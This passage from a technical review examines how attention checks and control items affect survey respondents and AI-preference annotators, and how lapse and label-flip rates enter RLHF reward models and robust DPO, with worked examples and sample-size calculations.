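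| Which Amazon departments have you bought from? | 4.7 when asked about each one, 3.7 when told to tick all that apply | None detected |
| Do you support the (fictitious) Data Sharing Act? | 46.5% after a question about users' control of their data, 9.1% after one about government surveillance | None detected |
| How important is television in your leisure time, from 0 to 10? | 5.4 after a scale of short viewing times, 4.6 after a scale of long ones | The difference disappeared |

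The television result could easily be chance. Its p-value was 0.075, and ten independent tests would have a 54% chance of producing at least one p-value that low even if the check had no effect.

Hauser and colleagues estimated that they had an 82% to 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. That estimate is fair for the tests of a direct effect on answers, such as fewer "don't know" responses or less agreement with contradictory statements. But most of the tests looked for a change in the size of another effect, which takes much more data to detect. For instance, if the check had halved the 13-point effect in the housing question, the survey would have had only about a 15% chance of detecting the change.

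Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, tested whether attention checks directly change how people describe themselves. Across two experiments, 816 full-time workers rated themselves from 1 to 7 on 24 statements about their conduct at work, such as whether they help absent colleagues. One experiment placed two instructed-response items among the statements for half of the participants. The other put an instructional manipulation check before the statements.

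In one experiment, the average rating was 5.64 with the instructed items and 5.54 without them. In the other, it was 5.33 with the check and 5.29 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The margin of error on the larger difference is about 0.14 points, so the true effect could be as large as a quarter of a point, or about a third of a standard deviation. Kung and colleagues also tested whether each statement reflected the same underlying trait in both groups. They found a discrepancy for only one of the 24 statements, in one of the experiments.

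The comparison groups had no check, so only the groups with one could lose people for failing it. The researchers removed 21 people from each of these groups. In the experiment with instructed items, the people removed had given lower ratings, so excluding them raised their group's average. The overall pattern was the same with them included.

### Why puzzles and opinions might differ

Hauser and colleagues conjecture that the check affects only questions that look tricky and have a right answer people can find by thinking harder. Kung and colleagues add that their statements were simple and concrete, which may have left little room for extra thought to change the answers.

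Careless participants in the 2015 experiments are unlikely to explain why the results differ from those of the 2016 surveys. Shamon and Berning (2020), in *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys*, report that 8% failed the check in one of those experiments, close to the 7% in the 2016 surveys. Experience with checks doesn't explain the difference either, because Kung and colleagues report that the 2015 effect did not depend on how familiar people were with them.

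If the conjecture is right, a project that collects preferences between AI answers could show both patterns. Suppose one answer contains an arithmetic mistake that is hard to spot. An annotator who has just seen a trick question may check the sums, find the mistake and choose the other answer. The same annotator's preference for long or short advice about necklaces probably wouldn't change. None of these experiments used AI answers, so this is a prediction, but it is a reason to test for reactivity separately on items with checkable errors and items that depend on taste.

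### Motivation and annoyance

Control items could also affect people's willingness to make an effort. Shamon and Berning randomly assigned members of two German survey panels, one paid and one unpaid, to questionnaires with or without attention checks. They compared how many people gave up, how many questions people skipped and how reliable the answers were, and concluded that the checks did more to motivate people than to discourage them. Some of the earlier studies they reviewed found a positive effect on later answers, and others found none.

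*Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures*, by Lundmark, Silber and colleagues, reports a Swedish experiment with about 3,800 people that gives a faint hint that checks annoy people. The eight groups that started with a check skipped between 0.81% and 1.19% of the questions, compared with 0.78% in the group without one. If checks made no difference, the group without one would still have a 1 in 9 chance of having the lowest rate. An effect this small would hardly matter for most surveys.

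*The impact of attentiveness interventions on survey data*, a 2025 experiment, tested interventions such as factual questions about the material. They had some effect on attention but no apparent effect on a subtler kind of error, in which two answers appear related only because the same person gave both in the same questionnaire.

### Warnings and socially approved answers

People who feel watched may give answers that make them look good. Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, tested this with warnings rather than control items. They assigned 1,168 Americans to see one of four messages or none at the start of a survey:

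- an "audit" message, which said that simple questions would test whether people were reading and that the researchers might discard the data of those who failed
- the same message with a reminder that answers were anonymous
- a request to commit to reading carefully
- a promise to show people how their opinions compared with the nation's

Everyone later took two attention checks, so the experiment measured the effect of the messages, not of the checks. The audit message raised the pass rate on the earlier check from 38% to 66%, while the promise of feedback had almost no effect (39%).

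Seven questions had a socially approved answer, such as saying that one had voted. People who saw no message gave 4.46 approved answers on average, and none of the messages detectably changed this average overall. But the commitment and feedback messages each raised it by about 0.4 among people with a university degree and, in the fitted model, lowered it by 0.6 to 0.7 among people who had not finished high school.

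If graduates really do vote more, a rise in socially approved answers could also mean more honest answers. Clifford and Jerit therefore compared the answers with official voting records. Of the 565 people who had not voted in 2010, 34% claimed to have voted. Among graduates who had not voted, the promise of feedback raised the share of false claims by an estimated 31 percentage points. The group was small, so the estimate is very imprecise, but it suggests that the promise led graduates to manage their image rather than answer more accurately.

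These changes distorted the relationship between education and voting, which a comparison of averages alone would not have shown. The correlation was 0.22 in the official records and 0.13 in the answers of people who saw no message. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.42 in the groups that saw one.

The audit message, which most resembles an announcement of control items, had no significant effect on socially approved answers at any level of education in the main analysis. That is reassuring for projects that tell annotators about gold questions. However, annotators who judge harmful or offensive text face many questions with a socially approved answer and could lose their jobs, so they could react more strongly.

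### More blank trials, slower responses

Both the presence and the number of control items can affect how people respond. In some reaction-time experiments, people press one of two keys when a stimulus appears and do nothing on blank catch trials. Researchers have assumed that more catch trials make people more cautious.

Lerche and Janczyk (2023), in *The influence of catch trials on response caution*, used a diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds. The model divides performance into three main parts. The drift rate is how quickly evidence builds up. The threshold separation is how much evidence the person requires, which measures caution. Non-decision time is the time spent on everything else in the response, such as taking in the stimulus and moving a finger to the key.

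Non-decision times were consistently longer with more catch trials. The results for drift rate and caution were less clear, possibly because people who see more blanks get less practice at the actual task. The extra catch trials therefore slowed responses without clearly changing how much evidence people wanted before deciding, so slower answers in a project with many control items may not be more careful.

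### How common cases move the line for borderline ones

More seriously, control items might change where people draw the line between categories. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 trials. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while students who saw a constant mix did not.

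Neither warning students about the change nor paying them to be consistent prevented the effect. In another version, blue dots became more common, and students then called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

The effect also occurred when people judged text. Eighty-four students read 240 short proposals for experiments and decided whether researchers should be allowed to run them. In one borderline proposal, participants would receive a plant that supposedly relieved itching but actually caused it. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical. For half of the students, that share later fell to 4%, and those students became more likely to reject borderline proposals.

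Other research on rare targets had found the opposite. For example, people who search simulated X-rays of luggage for weapons become less willing to report one when weapons are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues found that feedback could explain the conflict (*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, 2021). They repeated the dot experiment with 51 people, reducing the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the 2018 study. When they learned after each answer whether it was right, they called fewer of these dots blue.

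Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become stricter. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had already done the task with feedback showed no such broadening when they later did it without feedback. Feedback can therefore affect later judgments made without it.

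Control items could similarly change which AI answers annotators call harmful. Suppose 10% of the ordinary answers in a project are plainly harmful, and the developer replaces a fifth of the items with plainly harmful control items. Plainly harmful answers now make up 28% of what annotators see (0.8 × 10% + 20%). If annotators react like the students who saw more blue dots, they will call fewer borderline answers harmful. The AI model would then learn a more lenient standard than the annotators would have applied without the control items.

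Other quality measures would probably miss this shift in where annotators draw the line between harmful and acceptable answers. Annotators would still pass the control items, because a plainly harmful answer is far from the line. They would also answer repeated items consistently if they saw both copies after the shift.

The analogy is limited because Levari and colleagues tested making the target more common only with dots. In their text experiment, they only made unethical proposals rarer. Annotators also work from written guidelines, which may keep their judgments more consistent than the word "blue" does. Feedback on control items might even reverse the shift, though Lyu and colleagues gave feedback on every answer, including the ambiguous ones.

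Developers could avoid changing the mix by making 10% of the control items harmful, the same share as in the ordinary work. But then 200 control items would include only 20 harmful ones, too few for a good estimate of how often annotators miss harm. An even split between harmful and harmless would give 100 but would raise the overall share of harmful items from 10% to 18%.

### A randomised test for an annotation project

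A developer can measure these effects directly by varying the control items at random and having everyone judge the same ordinary answers. Four groups would separate the effects of presence, density and mix:

| Group | Share of control items | Content of the control items |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | 5% | Same mix as the ordinary work |
| C | 20% | Same mix as the ordinary work |
| D | 20% | All plainly harmful |

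Comparing A with B and C shows whether the presence and number of control items affect people's answers, and comparing C with D shows whether the content of those items does.

The shared ordinary answers should appear in the same order and positions for everyone. In groups with fewer control items, other ordinary answers can fill the empty places so everyone does the same amount of work. Pay, feedback and instructions should also be identical, because announcing checks may have its own effect. The developer should compare the groups as assigned, including annotators who fail control items, to avoid the one-sided exclusions in Kung and colleagues' experiments.

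It also helps to look at each shared answer separately, because random answering pulls the share of "harmful" judgments towards 50%. If control items make annotators more careful, that share should rise for an answer that 70% called harmful and fall for one that 30% called harmful. If control items instead change how readily annotators call an answer harmful, both shares should move in the same direction. Giving every group a short block of control items at the end would provide another measure of lapses.

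The number of annotators depends mostly on how much they differ from one another. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points between two groups, using the usual 5% significance level, and annotators call about half of the borderline answers harmful. The number needed in each group is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / 0.05²

V = s² + (0.25 − s²)/m

V is the variance of one annotator's average over m shared answers, and s is the standard deviation of annotators' underlying rates of saying "harmful". If s is 0.15, about two-thirds of annotators have a rate between 35% and 65%. The formula treats an annotator's judgments as independent given that annotator's rate.

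| Shared answers per annotator | s = 0.10 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 20 | 140 | 210 | 320 |
| 50 | 90 | 170 | 280 |
| 200 | 70 | 150 | 260 |

With 50 shared answers and s = 0.15, the developer needs about 170 annotators per group, or 680 for all four. Going from 50 to 200 shared answers reduces this number only slightly, because collecting more answers from each annotator does not average out the differences between annotators.

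A baseline helps much more. If every annotator first judges 50 similar answers with no control items, the developer can adjust for each person's tendency to say "harmful". Under the same assumptions, the number falls to about 50 per group, provided that tendency stays stable during the session.

With 170 annotators per group and no baseline, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. If the measured shift were one point, the 95% confidence interval would run from −2.5 to 4.5, so the developer could rule out a five-point shift but not a three-point one. Testing whether different kinds of people react in opposite ways, as Clifford and Jerit did, takes more data. To detect a five-point difference in the shift between two equally large subgroups, the developer would need about four times as many annotators, or 680 per group.

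## Error rates in reward learning from human preferences

Developers who know how often annotators lapse can include that rate in the formula that turns preference labels into rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) included such a rate in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early and influential paper on RLHF, but they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time instead of measuring how often they do.

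### A 10% chance of a random answer

Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. They chose the better clip, called the two equal or said they couldn't compare them. The reward model's formula for a choice was

P(choose A) = 0.05 + 0.9 · logistic(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the predicted rewards of the two clips. This is the usual lapse formula with λ = 10% and β = 1, so the probability of choosing the better clip never exceeds 95%. Christiano and colleagues explained that people have a constant chance of making an error, even when one clip is far better.

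The error term matters most when a label contradicts a confident prediction. Reward models learn by reducing the log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice. Suppose the model scores A 6 higher than B and the annotator chooses B. Without the error term, the model assigns that choice a probability of 0.25%, and the loss is 6.0. With the term, the probability is 5.2% and the loss is 2.95. If the model scores A 12 higher, the loss is 12.0 without the term and 3.0 with it.

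The term also weakens the label's effect on the model. Narrowing the gap of 6 by 0.1 would cut the loss by about 0.1 without the term but by only 0.004 with it, so training would adjust the model much less. This protects the reward model from a stray click, much as a flexible ceiling protected Wichmann and Hill's curve from one blink. But it slows learning when the annotator is right and the prediction is wrong.

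Christiano and colleagues report that their modifications to the basic method, including the error term, helped in early experiments. They later removed several components one at a time to see how much each contributed, but not the error term. Those tests also used artificial labels that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, so they couldn't have shown whether 10% was right for people.

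### What a wrong rate does to the rewards

If a share q of annotators choose A, solving the formula for the reward gap gives

r_A − r_B = ln[(q − λ/2)/(1 − q − λ/2)]

The same labels therefore imply different rewards under different lapse rates:

| Share choosing A | No lapses | λ = 10% | λ = 20% | λ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
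| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 | no upper limit | impossible |

At a lapse rate of 20%, annotators would choose A 90% of the time even if the gap between A and B were infinitely wide. At 40%, they would choose A 80% of the time, so an observed share of 90% must be due to chance or an incorrect lapse rate.

Assuming the wrong lapse rate changes large reward differences by a greater factor than small ones, so rescaling the rewards, as Christiano and colleagues did, does not correct the error. Suppose annotators choose an answer without a factual mistake 90% of the time, and a friendlier answer 60% of the time. If they never lapse, avoiding the mistake is worth 5.4 times as much to them as the friendlier tone. If they choose at random 10% of the time, it is worth 6.3 times as much. A developer who ignores these lapses will train an AI model that gives up too much accuracy for friendliness.

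### Taking the rate from control items

A developer could replace the assumed 10% with a measured rate in two steps:

1. Mix in pairs where one answer is so bad that the gap is very wide, such as a scrambled answer against a good one. If annotators choose the bad answer in a share c of these pairs, set λ = 2c.
2. Keep λ at that value in the formula, and fit the reward model to the ordinary labels.

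For example, 10 errors in 200 control items give a lapse rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 18%. Across that interval, the estimated reward gap ranges from 0.90 to 1.07 for a pair on which 70% chose A, and from 2.5 to 4.4 for a pair on which 90% did. Two hundred control items are therefore enough for fairly even pairs, but not for lopsided ones. Fitting λ and the rewards together would at least include this uncertainty in the reward estimates.

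The procedure also has to meet the four conditions for calibration, and the robot and Atari experiments show how each could fail. The first condition is that the correct answer is known. Each task had an official score, but an answer key based on those scores would have marked some useful labels as mistakes. The researchers had asked contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and the contractors' labels trained the robot better than labels based on the score did. In a racing game, contractors rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the AI system learned to play better than one trained on the real score.

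The error rate on control items must also apply to ordinary ones. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of one game, Qbert, were confusing, so a contractor who never misses a fallen robot in a control item might still guess on those clips. Errors must also be independent of the contractor, because a single rate gives too much weight to contractors who click at random and too little to careful ones. The control items must not change how people answer. If contractors recognise them and take extra care, the error rate on ordinary items is at least as high as the measured rate.

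### Methods that assume a flip rate

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the AI model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a starting version of the model. The size of that change serves as the reward.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted this method to labels that someone or something has flipped with probability ε. If p is the probability that an unflipped label favours A, then

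P(label favours A) = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

This is the lapse formula with λ = 2ε, because a random answer matches the true preference half the time. Christiano and colleagues' 10% lapse rate is therefore equivalent to a 5% flip rate.

Chowdhury and colleagues correct the loss instead of the probability. Let L(A) be the ordinary loss for a label that favours A, and L(B) the loss for one that favours B. When the label favours A, their robust DPO uses

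[(1 − ε) · L(A) − ε · L(B)]/(1 − 2ε)

Suppose the error rate ε is 10% and the true preference is for A. Nine labels in ten are correct and contribute (0.9 L(A) − 0.1 L(B))/0.8 each, while the tenth is wrong and contributes (0.9 L(B) − 0.1 L(A))/0.8. The L(B) terms cancel in the average, which is exactly L(A), the loss from a clean label.

An older method, conservative DPO, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other. The table compares the methods at a 10% flip rate. The "pull" is how fast the loss falls as the model narrows the gap.

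| Method | Gap inferred when 70% of labels favour A | Pull of one label that contradicts a gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Error term inside the probability | 1.10 | 0.02 |

If the flips are real, conservative DPO moves the gap in the wrong direction. With plenty of labels, robust DPO and the error term inside the probability, which Christiano and colleagues used, give the same gap. But a single surprising label has a stronger effect in robust DPO than in ordinary DPO, and almost none with the error term. Robust DPO relies on the correct labels to outweigh such labels.

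Correcting for flipped labels doesn't recover the lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues show that at a flip rate of ε, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs with clean data. That is 1.6 times as many at 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

The first test of robust DPO used film reviews, with 40% of the labels deliberately flipped. The AI model had to write positive reviews, which another model scored from 0 to 1. Robust DPO reached 0.99, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. This shows that the correction can work when the flip rate is known.

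Nobody knew the rate of flipped labels in Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Chowdhury and colleagues tried assuming 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and kept 10% because it gave the best accuracy on part of the test data. Robust DPO again beat the other two methods. The 10% setting doesn't show that annotators had flipped 10% of the labels, because the researchers tried no rate between 0% and 10%, and the test labels presumably contained errors as well. Accuracy also measures only whether the model ranks two answers in the same order as the label, while the assumed flip rate mostly changes the size of the gap between their scores.

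Estimates of the error rate vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, Chowdhury and colleagues settled on 10%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39%. A uniform flip rate of 39% would be hard to believe, because two annotators judging the same pair would then agree at most 52% of the time, even if everyone had the same preferences. According to the *Optimal Transport* paper, noise depends on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, so the 39% figure probably includes close calls and differences in taste as well as slips.

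### Estimating errors from the labels alone

Recent methods try to learn the error rate from the preference labels themselves. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate probability for each pair of answers that its label is flipped. They predict this probability from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the AI model, and the current gap between the model's scores for the two answers. Training alternates between updating these probabilities and updating the model. If the estimated probability for a pair exceeds 50%, training pushes the model away from the answer that the label favours.

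The labels for one pair aren't enough to determine both its flip probability and the true preference. As in the necklace example, an 80% share for A could reflect differing preferences or errors. The formula fits equally well if everyone prefers B and 80% of the labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues address this by fitting the flip probabilities early in training, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors.

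That may work for scattered mistakes, but a minority's preferences also differ from the general pattern. With the long and short necklace answers, a method that links flipped labels to length could discount labels from people who had read both answers and disagreed with the majority.

Flips may also be more common in one direction. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) includes a model with a separate flip rate for each direction. Suppose annotators lapse 20% of the time and always click on the left when they lapse. If A received 70% of the choices, the true reward gap is 0.51 if A was on the left and 1.95 if it was on the right. Assuming that lapses split evenly would give 1.10 in both cases.

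Finding individual flipped labels is harder than estimating an average rate. In simulations with known flips, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that one existing method detected nearly all of them but flagged 14% to 18% of the clean labels. About two-thirds of the labels it flagged were clean. The paper's own method did better on several measures, but its settings were tuned on clean validation data, which developers rarely have for matters of taste.

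Other methods estimate each annotator's reliability. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, multiply the reward gap by a personal β between −1 and 1. An ideal annotator has a β of 1, someone who clicks at random has 0, and someone who always works against the true rewards has −1. Their method does not need gold questions, which the older Crowd-BT needed for its first estimates of reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, as Dawid and Skene did, together with one hidden true preference for each pair. Ghafouri and colleagues, by contrast, treat some inconsistency as a sign that the person has no settled opinion.

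A personal β and a personal error rate describe different kinds of unreliability. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives formulas for both. An annotator with a β of 0.5 chooses the better answer 62% of the time when the gap in reward is 1 and 99.8% of the time when it is 12. An annotator with a β of 1 who reports the opposite of their choice 10% of the time, regardless of the gap, reports the better answer 68% and 90% of the time. The two annotators look similar on ordinary items, but very easy control items would separate them.

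Even with many annotators, preference data don't determine the rewards and β values uniquely. Shejole and colleagues point out that doubling every reward and halving every β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so they fix the scale by convention. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β also leaves the predictions unchanged, and the same ambiguity arises when requesters estimate workers' error rates without an answer key. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that choices between two answers can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that researchers need rankings of at least three answers to do so.

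### Fitting the noise to a known reward

The scale problem disappears if the researcher already knows the rewards. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, used known rewards to measure β, which they call the rationality level. In their tasks, the reward for moving around a grid depended on the colours of its squares. During a calibration phase, they gave the person four known rewards and asked for feedback five times on each. They chose the β that made this feedback most probable, then used it to infer an unknown reward from five more answers.

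With simulated people who made many errors, the fitted β led to much better inferences than the common default of 1, and almost matched the true β. Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. Suppose two candidate rewards favour opposite options, each by a margin of 2. If the person chooses the wrong option by mistake, the odds shift towards the wrong reward by about 7 to 1 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 when β = 5.

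Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring towards a low β when a good estimate isn't available. This advice doesn't carry over to lapse rates. When a researcher infers the reward gap between two options from how often each is chosen, too low a β stretches every gap by the same factor, while too high a lapse rate stretches wide gaps the most.

They also simulated people with systematic biases. For short-sighted people, who gave too little weight to later rewards, the fitted β was similar across rewards, so a calibrated value carried over to new tasks. For people who were too optimistic about good outcomes, β varied more across rewards, and fitting it was no better than using the default.

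In a study of seven people, each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards, and the researchers used four of the rewards to calibrate β for the fifth. They deliberately made demonstrations difficult by using slippery controls, and fitting β helped with this feedback. It made little difference for comparisons, which were easy and produced few errors. An error rate measured on one kind of feedback would therefore have been wrong for the other, even though the same people gave both.

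Ghosal and colleagues concede that the method requires them to "incept" a reward into someone's head. This is feasible with coloured squares. For AI answers, a developer could ask annotators to choose whichever answer contains more correct facts, and vary how many more it contains. This would measure how reliably annotators apply someone else's rule, which may differ from how reliably they report their own preferences.

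### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that collecting much more data about what people do can't replace known rewards without further assumptions. They model a person as a reward, R, which is what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns wants into actions and includes every bias and slip. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both parts from it.

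Any reward at all can fit the behaviour, because some planner will always turn it into the observed actions. Suppose an annotator usually chooses the longer answer and occasionally the shorter one. All of these explanations predict exactly the same choices:

| What the annotator wants | How this leads to choices |
|---|---|
| Long answers | Chooses what they want, apart from a few slips |
| Short answers | Chooses the opposite of what they want, apart from a few slips |
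| Exactly the choices they made, slips included | Never makes a mistake |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a habit that happens to produce these choices |

The third explanation takes revealed preference literally. Observing the annotator in more situations wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict what the person would do in every situation.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the reward and the planner. The third and fourth can be simpler than the first, because they only have to reproduce the behaviour, while the first also has to specify which choices were slips and how strong each bias is. The claim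 about the third and fourth is a conjecture and depends on using a reasonable programming language, but the second explanation is enough to show that simplicity won't identify the correct one.

Birnbaum resolved a similar ambiguity in his model of repeated choices by assuming that people usually choose the option they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption normative because it concerns what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observers can't learn from behaviour alone.

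Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows how a control item might help. Alice has a strong hand and decides to stay in against Bob, who is playing confidently. She may want to win money and believe, from her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. They note that in practice we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. We would then know what she believed, so her choice would show what she wants, provided she acts on it.

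### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much such assumptions help. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. They trained a neural network on how each kind of person behaved in 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.

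They scored each method by how much reward an ideal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals. The table shows the average as a percentage of the maximum:

| Method | Reward collected |
|---|---|
| Learn the biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn biases and rewards together, starting from a planner that makes no mistakes | 86.4% |
| Assume random errors that are rarer when they cost more | 79.7% |
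| Assume no mistakes | 67.0% |
| Learn biases and rewards together, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The method learned almost nothing about what the simulated people wanted unless it had known rewards or assumed that people are fairly competent. Known rewards worked only slightly better than assuming competence, an assumption that fit most of these simulated people.

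For people who made no mistakes, the flexible neural network recovered 86.9% of the reward, while an exact mathematical model recovered 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their experiments also differed greatly from an annotation project, since no annotator will answer 7,000 control items.

The method assumes that people plan the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this assumption "very strong" because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

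### How far a known answer reaches

With a known-answer item, the developer assumes that the annotator prefers a good answer to a scrambled one, which supplies part of what Armstrong and Mindermann say is missing. Under that assumption, an annotator who chooses the good answer 98% of the time can't always be picking the opposite of what they want.

However, they could still do so on every pair that isn't scrambled. The control items don't rule out that explanation, implausible as it is. Shah and colleagues' assumption that people handle similar tasks in the same way does rule it out, but that assumption often fails in milder ways. For example, Pisupati and colleagues' rats almost never missed a lit water spout but often lapsed when they had to judge a rate.

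The assumption that annotators lapse as often on ordinary comparisons as on control items is most plausible for random clicking, which doesn't depend on what the answers contain. It is much less plausible for mistakes caused by the content. Suppose annotators choose a scrambled answer 2% of the time, but choose a confident answer with a factual error over a hesitant correct one 30% of the time. The scrambled items imply a lapse rate of 4%, because a random click picks the wrong answer half the time. Lapses therefore account for only 2 of the 30 percentage points. A reward model using that lapse rate would put the correct answer ahead by 0.89 in log-odds. If all the annotators who chose the wrong answer would change their minds after learning about the error, the true gap is much larger.

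To correct for this, the developer would need control items that pair confident errors with hesitant correct answers, about facts that someone has checked. The result might reasonably apply to other factual questions that annotators find equally hard. It wouldn't apply to the choice between long and short advice about necklaces, because that choice has no fact to check.

For such choices, a developer could ask annotators to reconsider, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with lotteries. Using the revised answers relies on a different normative assumption, that the second answer is closer to what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky that gives some reason for caution. Participants judged which choice in a well-known gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one side.

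## Gold and duplicate pairs for monitoring preference annotators

To measure lapses in preference data, a developer needs control items that work for pairs of AI answers. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare two ways of monitoring annotators: checking their labels against an expert's, and showing them the same pair twice. In their model, an annotator gives a pair full attention with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The lapse rate is therefore 1 − η, so an annotator with η = 0.8 lapses on 20% of pairs.

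### Comparing labels with an expert's

Under this model, the share of pairs on which an annotator and an expert choose the same answer is

agreement = (1 + c̄η)/2

Here c̄ is the average of c = 4(p − 0.5)(p_e − 0.5) over all pairs. For each pair, p is the probability that an attentive annotator chooses A, and p_e is the probability that the expert does. If everyone prefers the same answer, c is 1, and an attentive annotator always agrees with the expert, while a coin-flipper agrees half the time. If the pair is a toss-up, c is 0, and paying attention doesn't change how often an annotator agrees with the expert.

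Suppose a company wants to distinguish a fully attentive annotator from one with η = 0.8, with about a 5% chance of misjudging either. The number of pairs the expert has to check depends heavily on how clear the preferences are:

| Chance that an attentive annotator, or the expert, picks the more popular answer | Agreement at η = 1 | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | about 30 |
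| 90% | 82% | 76% | about 440 |
| 60% | 52.0% | 51.6% | about 170,000 |

Liu and colleagues also calculated the minimum number of pairs any test would need, even one that used the true preference probability of every pair. On three of four preference datasets, an inspector would need 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to make the test's errors reasonably rare. The fourth dataset, Skywork, would need far fewer because most of its preferences are clear. If each annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly check would require inspecting a few hundred of them. They point out that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts to do the annotation.

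These figures may exaggerate the difficulty, because the preference probabilities did not come from many people judging the same pair. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset with the vaguest preferences, the researchers used a reward model's predictions, adjusted to match how often they were right. When a model can't predict which answer people will choose, it gives a probability of about 50%, even if every annotator finds the choice easy.

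An expert with unusual tastes causes a different problem. If 80% of attentive annotators prefer long answers and the expert always prefers short ones, c is −0.6. A typical attentive annotator then agrees with the expert only 20% of the time and looks worse than someone who flips a coin, who would agree about 50% of the time.

### Showing the same pair twice

Duplicate pairs avoid this problem because they compare annotators only with themselves. Liu and colleagues use δ for how much an attentive annotator wavers. At δ = 0 they always repeat their answer, and at δ = 1 they repeat it only half the time. The share of duplicates on which an annotator gives the same answer is

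agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

This works well if the company knows δ and δ is small. At δ = 0.02, the value in most of the researchers' simulations, about 60 duplicates are enough to distinguish η = 1 from η = 0.8 with a 5% chance of each type of error. It takes about 200 duplicates at δ = 0.2 and about 860 at δ = 0.5.

But duplicates alone can't reveal δ. An annotator who repeats 90% of their answers may have η = 0.8 and δ = 0, meaning they lapse on a fifth of pairs and answer the rest consistently, or η = 1 and δ = 0.2, meaning they never lapse but find some choices close. Both give exactly 90%, so more duplicates would only measure that rate more precisely.

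Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, but they tested the method on simulated annotators, so they had no repeated human judgments to check this against. Other evidence suggests higher values. People reverse 15% to 30% of ordinary choices between gambles, which would mean a δ of 0.3 to 0.6 if all the reversals came from wavering. In the small study where people judged AI answers again after three days, even choices first marked "much better" held only 73.9% of the time, which would mean a δ of 0.52 on the same assumption. Lapses and real changes of mind may account for some of these reversals, but a δ of 0.02 still looks too low.

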